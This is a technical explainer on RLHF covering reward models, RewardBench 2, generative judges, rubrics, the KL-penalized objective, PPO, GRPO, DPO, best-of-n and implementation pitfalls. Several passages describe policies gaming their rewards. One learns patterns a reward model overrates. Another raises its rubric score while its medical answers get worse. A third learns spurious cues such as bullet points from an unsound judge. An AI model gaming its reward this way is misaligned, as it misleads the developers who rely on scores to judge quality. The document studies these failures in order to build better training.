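Another approach is to give each answer a distribution of scores. The gentle and mixed answers could then have similar averages but different spreads. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that, for bell-shaped distributions, comparisons alone are not enough to determine the spread. A 60% win rate could come from a small average gap with little spread or a large gap with a lot of spread. The paper adds coarse quality labels for individual answers to determine the scale.

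A distribution of scores doesn't determine what the assistant should do. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) trains the policy directly so that repeated answers reflect the spread of opinion in a group. That makes minority views visible, but it doesn't give more people what they want. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, an assistant that answers in those proportions gives users their preferred answer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if it always answers A. To do better than 60%, the assistant needs information about who is asking, or it has to ask what they want.

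Developers can also choose a rule for combining preferences and state it openly. They might maximise the average benefit across types of user, or refuse any answer that one group finds unacceptable. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites work on when maximising the average gives the best single policy. That work also found that maximising the average can require knowing which rater, or which type of rater, made each choice, and many datasets omit this information. Arrow's theorem still applies to an explicit rule, but people can debate it more easily than a rule that emerges from the mix of comparisons in a dataset.

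### Testing a reward model

The basic test of a reward model is to give it answers whose correct order is known and count how often it ranks them correctly. *RewardBench* (2024) did this with pairs of answers to questions about chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from unpublished conversations with real users, and the reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

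The benchmark averages scores from six categories: factuality, maths, safety, staying on topic, following precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u"), and ties. The ties category has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, without scoring red much higher than green.

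| Reward model | How it judges | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Single score | 84.1 |
| Auto-Rubric with Qwen3-32B | Marks against a rubric | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model used as a judge | 79.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Single score | 76.5 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | Writes out a judgement | 71.0 |
| RRM-32B | Writes out a judgement | 70.1 |

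These figures come from Malik and colleagues and from *Skill-RM* (2026). The small Skywork model led the table in 2025 and was still a leading point of comparison a year later. It scored 98.4 on staying on topic but only 66.3 on following precise instructions. Five smaller models from the same family, trained on the same comparisons, scored between 61 and 76, according to *PoEM* (2026), so the choice of starting model strongly affects the score. Stanford AIMS Lab, whose *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 systems, does not consider the benchmark saturated.

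General models have become strong judges as well. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from late 2025 on RewardBench 2 questions split into pairs. GPT-5 without extended reasoning chose the correct answer 93.4% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro 92.0%. These scores are not directly comparable with the much lower ones in the table, because each pair contains only one wrong answer, while the standard test has three per question. If the three comparisons were independent, 92% on pairs would mean about 78% on the standard test.

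On PPE-Preference, a benchmark that counts whichever answer a person preferred as correct, the same two models scored 66.6% and 62.7%. Disagreement between people probably explains much of the drop. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, a model that always picks the majority's answer will still be marked wrong 40% of the time.

Newer benchmarks test more specific skills. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two of them. One checks whether the position of an error in a long document affects the score. The other, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), tests whether a reward model can follow one user's criteria when both answers are of similar overall quality.

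### Whether a better test score means a better assistant

It depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, an assistant writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers, and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen answers. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.)

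The relationship was much weaker when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train an assistant with PPO. The assistant averaged 54.1 across nine tasks before this training. Very poor reward models helped less, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised the average to about 60. Some of the highest scorers hardly helped, because they started from a different model than the assistant did. Even reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct did badly with an assistant that shared their base model but had different post-training. The researchers advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model instead of using that reward model directly.

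Other studies agree that the test is a poor guide to training, especially for the highest-scoring reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that benchmark scores were informative overall but specific weaknesses mattered more. Training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model made the assistant's answers longer, while their length stayed stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

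In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. The main experiments used another reward model's scores as a proxy for true quality, but the pattern was similar when a GPT model judged the results.

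Their explanation is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some affect training more than others. A mistake about an answer the policy almost never writes has little effect, and some mistakes even help. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. The policy was initially much more likely to write the mediocre answer, so training on the true rewards made that answer dominant and progress stalled. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy learned to write the best one without stalling. They designed a version of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to do harm, and it usually predicted training results better, though still not well.

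Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model can rank all the answers correctly but give them such similar scores that the policy has little to learn from.

### Written judgements and rubrics

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, usually on which of two answers is better. Developers can train one on human comparisons or give a general model suitable instructions, which is a form of AI feedback. They must then convert the verdict into a number that reinforcement learning can use. A common method, which *RRC* (2026) uses as its baseline, rewards an answer with the probability that the model assigns to naming it the winner. *EnGRICH* (2026) instead runs a tournament among several answers and converts their ranks into rewards. With four answers, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so the best of four poor answers gets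 the same reward as the best of four excellent ones.

Developers can also check the reasons a judge writes. Lai and colleagues trained the same assistant with two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored 87.9% and 88.5% on the paired version of RewardBench 2. The assistant improved with the first judge and got worse with the second, although its reward rose steadily in both cases. When RRM-32B chose correctly, its reasons were unsound 37% of the time, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B. In the paper's example, a user says a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but its stated reason is that the reply has bullet points, so an assistant trained by that judge may learn to write bullet points.

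Across the judges used in training, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.38 with the assistant's final quality. The correlation rose to 0.92 when only correct verdicts with sound reasons were counted. The difference is large, but it rests on a handful of judges, and Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. Training a judge for correct verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. On one benchmark, this training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%.

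A judge that writes out its reasoning before answering does not always produce a better assistant. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the best assistant trained with such a judge reached a rating of 803, while the best one trained with a judge that gave only its answer reached 961. The first assistant later fell to 501, lower than the 542 reached at the same point by an assistant that learned from an untrained reasoning judge. Testing the judge beforehand would not have shown when to stop training the assistant.

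A rubric splits the judgement into separate criteria, such as whether a medical answer asks about symptoms, mentions side effects and recommends emergency care when needed. A model marks each criterion, and a formula combines the marks. Developers can change the standard by editing a criterion, without collecting new comparisons. Anyone who reads the formula can also see how it weights competing aims.

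The formula that combines the criteria into a reward matters as much as the criteria themselves. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained assistants on medical rubrics and tested them on separate criteria written by clinicians, with an AI model marking the answers. When the reward was a total of separately marked criteria, the rubric score rose, but the answers became less appropriate than those of the untrained model. A total lets an answer make up for a buried emergency referral by covering many minor points. The paper proposes a stricter formula in which success on some criteria cannot offset failure on others.

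Strict marking has a drawback too, because a model that must follow two instructions to earn any marks gets no signal until it happens to follow both. Shang and colleagues trained a small model on this kind of task. When it got half marks for following one instruction, it sometimes learned only the easier one, while all-or-nothing marking taught it both. Either method worked if the two instructions were about equally easy at the start. But in some of their other experiments, all-or-nothing marking failed where half marks succeeded.

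## Training the assistant to raise its score

By this stage, the developer has a fine-tuned assistant and a reward model that can score its answers. Training the assistant only to maximise its average score would reduce the variety of its answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that an assistant perfectly trained this way would write only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. A thousand people who asked for a poem about the sea would all get the same poem. This would happen even with a flawless reward model, because the training goal doesn't reward variety. Researchers had already seen milder versions of this problem, with repetitive and less fluent text, in translation, summarisation and story writing.

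RLHF therefore uses a goal that also counts how far the policy has moved from the model it started as.

### The goal and its exact solution

For a prompt x, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here y is an answer that the policy writes, r(x, y) is its score from the reward model, and π₀ is the starting model, usually the fine-tuned one. The number β sets the price of moving away from π₀. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved:

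KL(π, π₀) = average of ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy answers prompt x with y. Both averages are over the policy's answers and, in practice, over many prompts. The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise.

The penalty can also help define the task. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a given style, they asked raters about the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

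This goal has an exact solution, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues show in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023):

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks whether 1900 was a leap year. The starting model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no", the correct answer, 20% of the time. The reward model gives "yes" a score of 0 and "no" a score of 1. With β at 0.5, the weight of "no" is 0.2 × exp(2), or 1.48, while "yes" keeps its weight of 0.8. The best policy then answers "no" with probability 1.48/(1.48 + 0.8), or 65%.

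| β | Chance of the correct answer | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.003 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.61 |

To see why the solution is right, substitute it into the goal, which becomes

β × ln Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*).

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is the one that minimizes the second divergence, which is zero only when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof and notes that the same mathematics underlies variational inference, a standard way of approximating probability distributions.

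Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, because the extra factor appears in both the product and Z(x) and cancels. It therefore doesn't matter here that reward model scores have no fixed zero. Their scale does matter, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 to keep the scale consistent.

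The solution also quantifies the problem of raters who want different things. If 60% of raters prefer one answer to another, the fitted score gap is about 0.41. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, the best policy keeps the 60–40 split when β is 1 but writes the majority's choice 98% of the time when β is 0.1.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real assistant, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. Korbak and colleagues suggest treating the starting model as a prior belief, the scores as evidence, and π* as the updated belief. This view distinguishes choosing the wrong target from choosing the right one but not reaching it. They concede that it helps little with choosing settings. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end up quite different distances from the starting model, so in some experiments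 they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL.

### One PPO update

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. To apply it to text, developers treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as one action.

An update starts with a batch of prompts, and the policy generates an answer to each. Suppose one prompt is the leap-year question, and partway through training the policy answers "No it wasn't", with each word as one token. The reward model gives the finished answer a score of 1.

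The usual implementation then subtracts the KL penalty token by token, using β × ln(policy probability/starting probability). The policy is now twice as likely to write "No" as the starting model was, so with β at 0.1, the penalty for that word is 0.07. The policy has become less likely to write "wasn't", so the penalty for that word is negative, and subtracting it raises the score slightly. After these adjustments, the answer's score is 0.95.

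Whether 0.95 is a good score depends on the prompt, so PPO uses a value model to predict, before each token, how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is the reward that followed minus this prediction.

| Token | Policy probability | Starting probability | KL charge | Reward still to come | Value model's prediction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
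| it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| wasn't | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.02 | 1.02 | 1.05 | −0.03 |

The value model predicts a low score before the first word because the policy still gets this question wrong more often than not. Once the policy has written "No", a good score is almost certain, so that word gets nearly all the credit. Most implementations use a more elaborate estimate, generalised advantage estimation, which reduces noise by blending the final result with the value model's later predictions.

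The last step changes the policy. A positive advantage calls for a higher probability and a negative one for a lower probability. Generating answers is expensive, so developers often take several training steps on each batch, and by the second step the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers. PPO keeps track of this with a ratio, the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and maximises the average over all tokens of

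min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage).

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearest limit. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, raising the probability of "No" from 0.40 to 0.48 improves this quantity, but raising it further does not. Lowering the probability of "wasn't" improves it only until the probability reaches 0.32. If a step has moved a probability in the wrong direction, taking the minimum leaves the ratio unclipped, so training can fully correct the mistake.

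Even with clipping, training on other tokens can push this token's probability past 0.48, because it changes the same weights. Clipping still made a large difference in Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that an untrained policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping. With neither clipping nor a penalty, it averaged −0.39, largely because of a very poor result on one task.

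Clipping, which people easily confuse with the KL penalty, limits how far the policy moves in one update, measured from the version that wrote the current batch. A policy could still take thousands of small clipped steps and end up writing nonsense that scores well, so the KL penalty limits its total movement from the starting model.

After these steps, the developer throws the answers away and the updated policy writes new ones. The developer trains the value model alongside the policy to reduce the squared error of the value model's predictions.

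The procedure keeps four models in memory. The policy writes the answers and becomes the finished assistant. A frozen copy of the starting model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. The reward model scores finished answers, and the value model predicts those scores. The value model is often as large as the policy and is also being trained, so it adds a good deal of memory and computation. To reduce the load for InstructGPT, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, and made the value model from a copy of the reward model. OpenAI also mixed ordinary text prediction into this stage, because RLHF alone had lowered the model's results on some public language tests.

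### GRPO: a group of answers in place of the value model

The value model's main job is to say what score to expect on a prompt. Another way to find out is to answer the same prompt several times and take the average. DeepSeek built group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) on this idea in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The advantage of an answer is

(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation.

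Suppose four answers to one prompt score 1, 3, 3 and 5. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, and the two average answers do not contribute to this change. The clipped update is the same as in PPO.

DeepSeek removed the value model partly to save memory and partly because the reward model usually gives a score only at the end of an answer, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token. Comparing answers to the same prompt also suits reward models, because their scores are not comparable across prompts.

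In return, GRPO is less precise, because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In "No it wasn't", all three words would get an equal push. DeepSeek also tried scoring each step of a solution separately, which restores some of this precision but requires a reward model that can score individual steps.

DeepSeek trained the first GRPO model, which had 7 billion parameters, on about 144,000 maths questions, with 64 answers to each. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek set β at 0.04 and moved the KL penalty from the reward to the training loss to avoid complicating the advantages. It took only one training step per batch, and the ratio is always 1 at the first step, so clipping had no effect.

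Dividing by the standard deviation gives four answers that score 2.9, 3, 3 and 3.1 the same advantages as the four that scored 1, 3, 3 and 5. If the small differences are only noise in the reward model, the policy learns from them just as strongly. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this weakens the learning signal on hard problems, where one success among many failures can be the most useful answer in the batch. If one answer out of 64 is correct, its advantage is 7.9 with the division and 0.98 without it.

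When all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the computing power used to write them is wasted. This is common with verifiable rewards, since a problem may be so easy that all the answers are right or so hard that all are wrong. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) filters prompts before the policy answers them. DAPO, an earlier variant, addresses the waste through its sampling method.

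With an automatic check in place of the reward model, GRPO needs only the policy and the starting model. Many developers of reasoning models also drop the KL penalty, which makes the starting model unnecessary too. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve maths problems using tools, does this to encourage exploration. With β at zero, the exact solution no longer applies, and the best policy is again one that writes only top-scoring answers. This is probably less of a problem for maths than for poems, because many differently worded maths solutions can earn full marks.

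One drawback of clipping in long answers is that a token stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes the limit, even if it is a rare word that began the crucial step of a solution. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) calculates one ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token. CISPO caps the ratio but lets every token keep contributing. Both methods came from developers training very large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and tend to have unstable ratios. Lambert says the benefits are smaller, and less studied, in academic-scale experiments.

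### DPO: learning from comparisons directly

The exact solution gives the best policy for a set of scores. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around to find the scores for which a given policy would be best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β × ln[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β × ln Z(x).

The last term is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two scores, so the term cancels. Write c for the answer the rater chose and d for the one the rater rejected. The gap between their scores is

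gap = β × ln[π(c|x)/π₀(c|x)] − β × ln[π(d|x)/π₀(d|x)].

DPO puts this gap into the same loss that developers use for a reward model:

loss = −ln[1 / (1 + exp(−gap))].

The formula uses only probabilities from the policy and the starting model. Developers can therefore train the policy on comparisons as they would train a reward model, without separate scores or a value model. If the comparisons are fixed, developers can compute the starting model's probabilities once and then remove that model from memory.

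In the leap-year example, suppose a rater prefers "no". At the start the policy and the starting model are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability of "no" from 20% to 65%, with β at 0.5, the gap becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. The exact solution gives the same policy for scores of 0 and 1.

Further training would keep widening the gap, though, because the loss on a single comparison always falls as the gap grows. If many raters had judged the pair and 73% of them had preferred "no", the loss would be lowest at a gap of 1. Most datasets contain only one judgement of each pair, so the final gap depends on how the network generalises and when the developer ends the run.

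Each DPO training step adjusts the policy to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The adjustment is strongest when the policy's implied scores rank the rejected answer higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. They reported that DPO matched or outperformed PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, though such comparisons depend heavily on how well each method is set up.

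When DPO trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons, the policy's own new answers are never judged. In PPO, the reward model scores the policy's current answers, even if the comparisons used to train the reward model are old. If the policy develops a new fault, the reward model may penalise it, while DPO's data may contain no example of it.

The loss allows this kind of drift. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers each start with a probability of 2%, and training lowers the chosen one to 1% and the rejected one to 0.1%. With β at 0.5, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.27, even though the policy is now less likely to write the answer the rater preferred. The probability taken from these two answers has gone to others that nobody has judged.

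DPO also cannot learn from prompts without comparisons, such as those that OpenAI used in InstructGPT's last stage. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO model could label its own answers to such prompts. DPO also has difficulty when the compared answers came from a different model, as they do in most public datasets. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned the starting model on the chosen answers to bring it closer to the data.

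Developers can restore some of what DPO lacks by training in rounds, as Meta did with Llama 3. In each round, the latest policy generates new answers, and raters or a reward model compare them. This extra judging makes DPO less simple.

### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model involves no training at all. In best-of-n sampling, the user sees only the highest-scoring of n answers from the starting model. The model's weights stay the same, but the user gets answers from what is in effect a new policy, and its distance from the starting model has a well-known formula:

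KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived by ranking all possible answers by score on a scale from 0 to 1. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n answers lands at rank u with relative probability n × uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that quantity gives the formula. The KL is 0.64 for four answers, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. It grows slowly because each doubling of n adds at most about 0.69.

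Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. It is accurate when the model will almost never write the same answer twice, as with a long essay, but it can be far off for short answers. In the leap-year example, the best of four is "no" 59% of the time, and the true KL is 0.36. If there are only two possible answers and they start out equally likely, the true KL never exceeds 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

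Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n answers beats a single answer from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the reward model. That limit is 80% for four answers and 94% for 16, so raising it by 14 percentage points takes four times as much computing power. Still, several studies have found that best-of-n wins more often than reinforcement learning does for the same KL.

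The main drawback of generating n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one is that the developer pays for all n every time somebody uses the assistant. Rafailov and colleagues call this impractical even for moderate n. In their dialogue experiment, the results stopped improving at 128 answers.

Developers can avoid this repeated computation by generating the answers in advance and fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring ones. They usually call this rejection sampling, although Korbak and colleagues use the term more strictly to mean discarding unacceptable answers and trying again until one passes. Meta used the best of n answers to fine-tune Llama 2. This method is as stable as any supervised fine-tuning, but the policy learns only from the highest-scoring answers and isn't directly trained to avoid the others.

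### What each method needs

| Method | Models used besides the policy | New answers during training | Typical use in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Starting, reward and value models | Yes | RLHF with a reward model |
| GRPO and variants | Reward model or automatic check; starting model if there is a KL penalty | Yes, a group for each prompt | Reasoning models with verifiable rewards |
| DPO | Starting model | No, unless developers work in rounds | Training on existing comparisons |
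| Best-of-n | Reward model | No training | Spending more computing power on each answer |
| Rejection sampling | Reward model or automatic check | Yes, before each round of fine-tuning | Selecting examples for supervised fine-tuning |

The division between PPO and GRPO is a matter of habit. Either algorithm can use either kind of reward, as Cameron Wolfe points out in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*. DeepSeek used GRPO to train V3, a general assistant, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits it with bringing the model closer to human preferences and raising benchmark scores. GRPO has become very common in reasoning models, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*.

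DPO spread for practical reasons. When it appeared in May 2023, many groups outside the large companies were trying and failing to reproduce RLHF, and most open assistants had only supervised fine-tuning. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that people still didn't find the right data and settings until about autumn. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted a surge of open research on post-training.

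Even PPO and GRPO now often learn from answers written by a slightly outdated version of the policy. A reasoning model may write 100,000 tokens or more on one problem, and waiting for the slowest answer in each batch would leave most processors idle. Many developers therefore generate answers on one set of machines while another set trains the policy, so the policy may change before training uses an answer.

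## Why implementation details decide whether training works

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how a code change flipped the sign of the reward when researchers were training GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone. Raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when the run had finished.

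The text stayed fluent because the bug flipped a second sign. Training maximizes the score minus the KL penalty, r − β × KL. If that whole expression changes sign, training rewards both low scores and moving away from normal text, and the model ends up writing gibberish. The bug also flipped the sign of the penalty itself, which cancelled the first flip for that term, so the model in effect trained on −r − β × KL. The best policy for that goal is the starting model reweighted towards the answers raters like least. In the leap-year example, with β at 0.5, the chance of the correct answer would fall from 20% to 3% instead of rising to 65%.

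Ordinary software tests are poor at catching this kind of error. A typical test gives a function a known input and compares the output with a known answer. A flipped sign is valid code, so nothing crashes, and nobody knows in advance exactly what a correctly trained model will write. Bugs were also harder to find because Ziegler and colleagues' system collected ratings, trained the reward model and trained the policy all at once. A bug in any part broke the whole process, and they could often find it only by running one part on its own for a while. OpenAI suggested letting any rater who saw something badly wrong halt the run, much as Toyota workers can pull a cord to stop the assembly line.

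### Reproducing OpenAI's early work

A flipped sign is plainly a mistake, but many other implementation details are choices that look harmless and may be missing from a research paper. Two open projects ran into such details when they rebuilt OpenAI's early work.

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) covers the 2019 project. Hugging Face's researchers had OpenAI's code, but it ran only on one type of rented machine, and part of the original data was lost. They closely matched OpenAI's learning curves on the story tasks. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the 2020 summarisation project and listed 25 implementation details.

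Some of these details ensure that both probabilities in PPO's ratio are calculated the same way. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, gives the same token a different probability each time. The ratio then differs from 1 before the policy has changed, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Both projects turned dropout off, as OpenAI had.

Sampling temperature can cause a similar error. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier. If a token has a probability of 80% and there is only one alternative, a temperature of 0.7 raises it to 88%. Training code that ignores the temperature uses 80%, even though the policy sampled the token with a probability of 88%. In an informal test, Hugging Face found that KL then rose faster than expected and results got worse.

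Another detail affects whether the model learns to stop writing. Texts in a batch differ in length, so software fills out the short ones with a padding token, which training ignores. Programmers often use the end-of-text token as padding. Training then ignores the real endings too, and the model may keep writing after its summary is complete. Huang and colleagues used a separate token for padding.

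The reward model learns to score an answer only at its end token, so an answer without one has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such answers a fixed score of −1, which keeps the reward defined and discourages rambling.

The least obvious detail was in Adam, the standard algorithm for deciding how far to change each weight. Adam divides each change by a measure of recent gradient sizes plus a small constant, which prevents division by almost zero. OpenAI used the software library TensorFlow, where the constant stays fixed. In PyTorch, which Hugging Face used, the same setting is in effect multiplied by

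√(1 − dᵗ),

where t is the number of the training step and d is a decay rate, usually 0.999. This factor is only about 0.03 at the first step and approaches 1 over several thousand steps. The smaller constant makes the early changes to the weights larger.

Early in training, the KL between the old and new policies was about six times as large with PyTorch's Adam as in OpenAI's run, and PPO clipped ratios 4.4 times as often. The numbers nearly matched once Hugging Face wrote its own TensorFlow-style Adam. The difference hardly affected the performance of the smallest GPT-2, but in one run with the largest, KL reached 17.5 against a target of 6. Two teams could therefore use the same published settings and get quite different training runs.

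Even the same code can give different results. Huang and colleagues trained models of three sizes, repeating each run with four random seeds. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But two of the 1-billion-parameter runs earned higher rewards while GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, and the policy had started running words together without spaces. The reward model probably contributed, since at that size its choices matched GPT-3.5's in only about 40% of comparisons.

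Hugging Face did not fully reproduce the 2019 summarisation results. One run took almost four days and cost about $3,000 in computer rental. The reward rose, but the model did not learn to copy sentences as OpenAI's had.

### Which PPO choices kept training stable

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) tested many of PPO's options on a 7-billion-parameter model. In the ordinary PPO run, the training loss was steady and the reward rose at first. But the answers were not getting better, according to human judges and GPT-4, because the policy had learned patterns that the reward model overrated.

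Three other measurements revealed the problem: KL divergence from the starting model changed sharply, answers got longer, and perplexity fell, meaning the policy gave its own text increasingly high probability. The researchers then used these measurements to compare ways of keeping PPO stable.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| KL penalty on each token | Essential for long, stable runs |
| Rescaling rewards and capping extreme ones | Helped at first, but longer runs could still fail |
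| Dividing rewards by their running spread, with no cap | No clear benefit |
| Bonus for varied output | Very sensitive to settings and code; no clear advantage over the KL penalty |
| Training the value model before PPO begins | More stable |
| Starting the value model from the fine-tuned model instead of the reward model | Similar results |
| Starting the policy without supervised fine-tuning | Failed |

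Their combined recipe, PPO-max, stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, human judges preferred its answers 62% of the time, preferred the fine-tuned model's 5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. The gap on helpfulness was smaller, at 44% to 30%.

These findings may not carry over to every system. Anthropic had used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 and seen no significant effect, while Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 and found the penalty critical. The two teams had different models, data and reward models, so both may have been right about their own systems. A newcomer who copied Anthropic's setting could easily have concluded that the penalty was useless.

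Zheng and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps, but starting PPO with the 200-step version gave poor results. A team that stopped there to save money would not have seen the problem from the accuracy figure.

### The same problem in reasoning models

The more recent evidence comes mainly from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses the same kinds of update algorithm but a much more reliable reward.

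DeepSeek reported a score of 47% on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest, after training Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tried to match that result. They trained the same base model with plain GRPO, got 30%, and suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details. After making four changes, they reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

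| Version, with each change added to the last | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Leave answers cut off by the length limit out of training | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the length limit | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Replace prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50% |

Before the first change, an answer that was cut off at the length limit got the same reward as a wrong one, even if its reasoning was sound. The change removed that misleading signal. The gradual penalty later discouraged excessive length without such a sudden drop in reward.

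The team helped the policy explore by raising the upper clipping limit from the usual 20% to 28% and leaving the lower one at 20%. With an upper limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. A token at 90% has no effective limit, since 20% more would take it past 100%. Training therefore favours what the model already does, and its answers to a question become nearly identical.

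GRPO averages first over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Long passages of repetition or gibberish therefore got only a weak penalty. Weighting all tokens equally corrected this. It added just one point, but the team kept it because training became more stable.

The gain from each change depends partly on the order in which the team added the changes, and a gain of a point or two could be due to chance. The 20-point total is much less likely to be due to chance.

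### Settings that raise the ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing such choices, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model solving maths problems. They described each training run with a curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ).

R(C) is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the share it solves at the start. A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches. M is the number of GPU-hours needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

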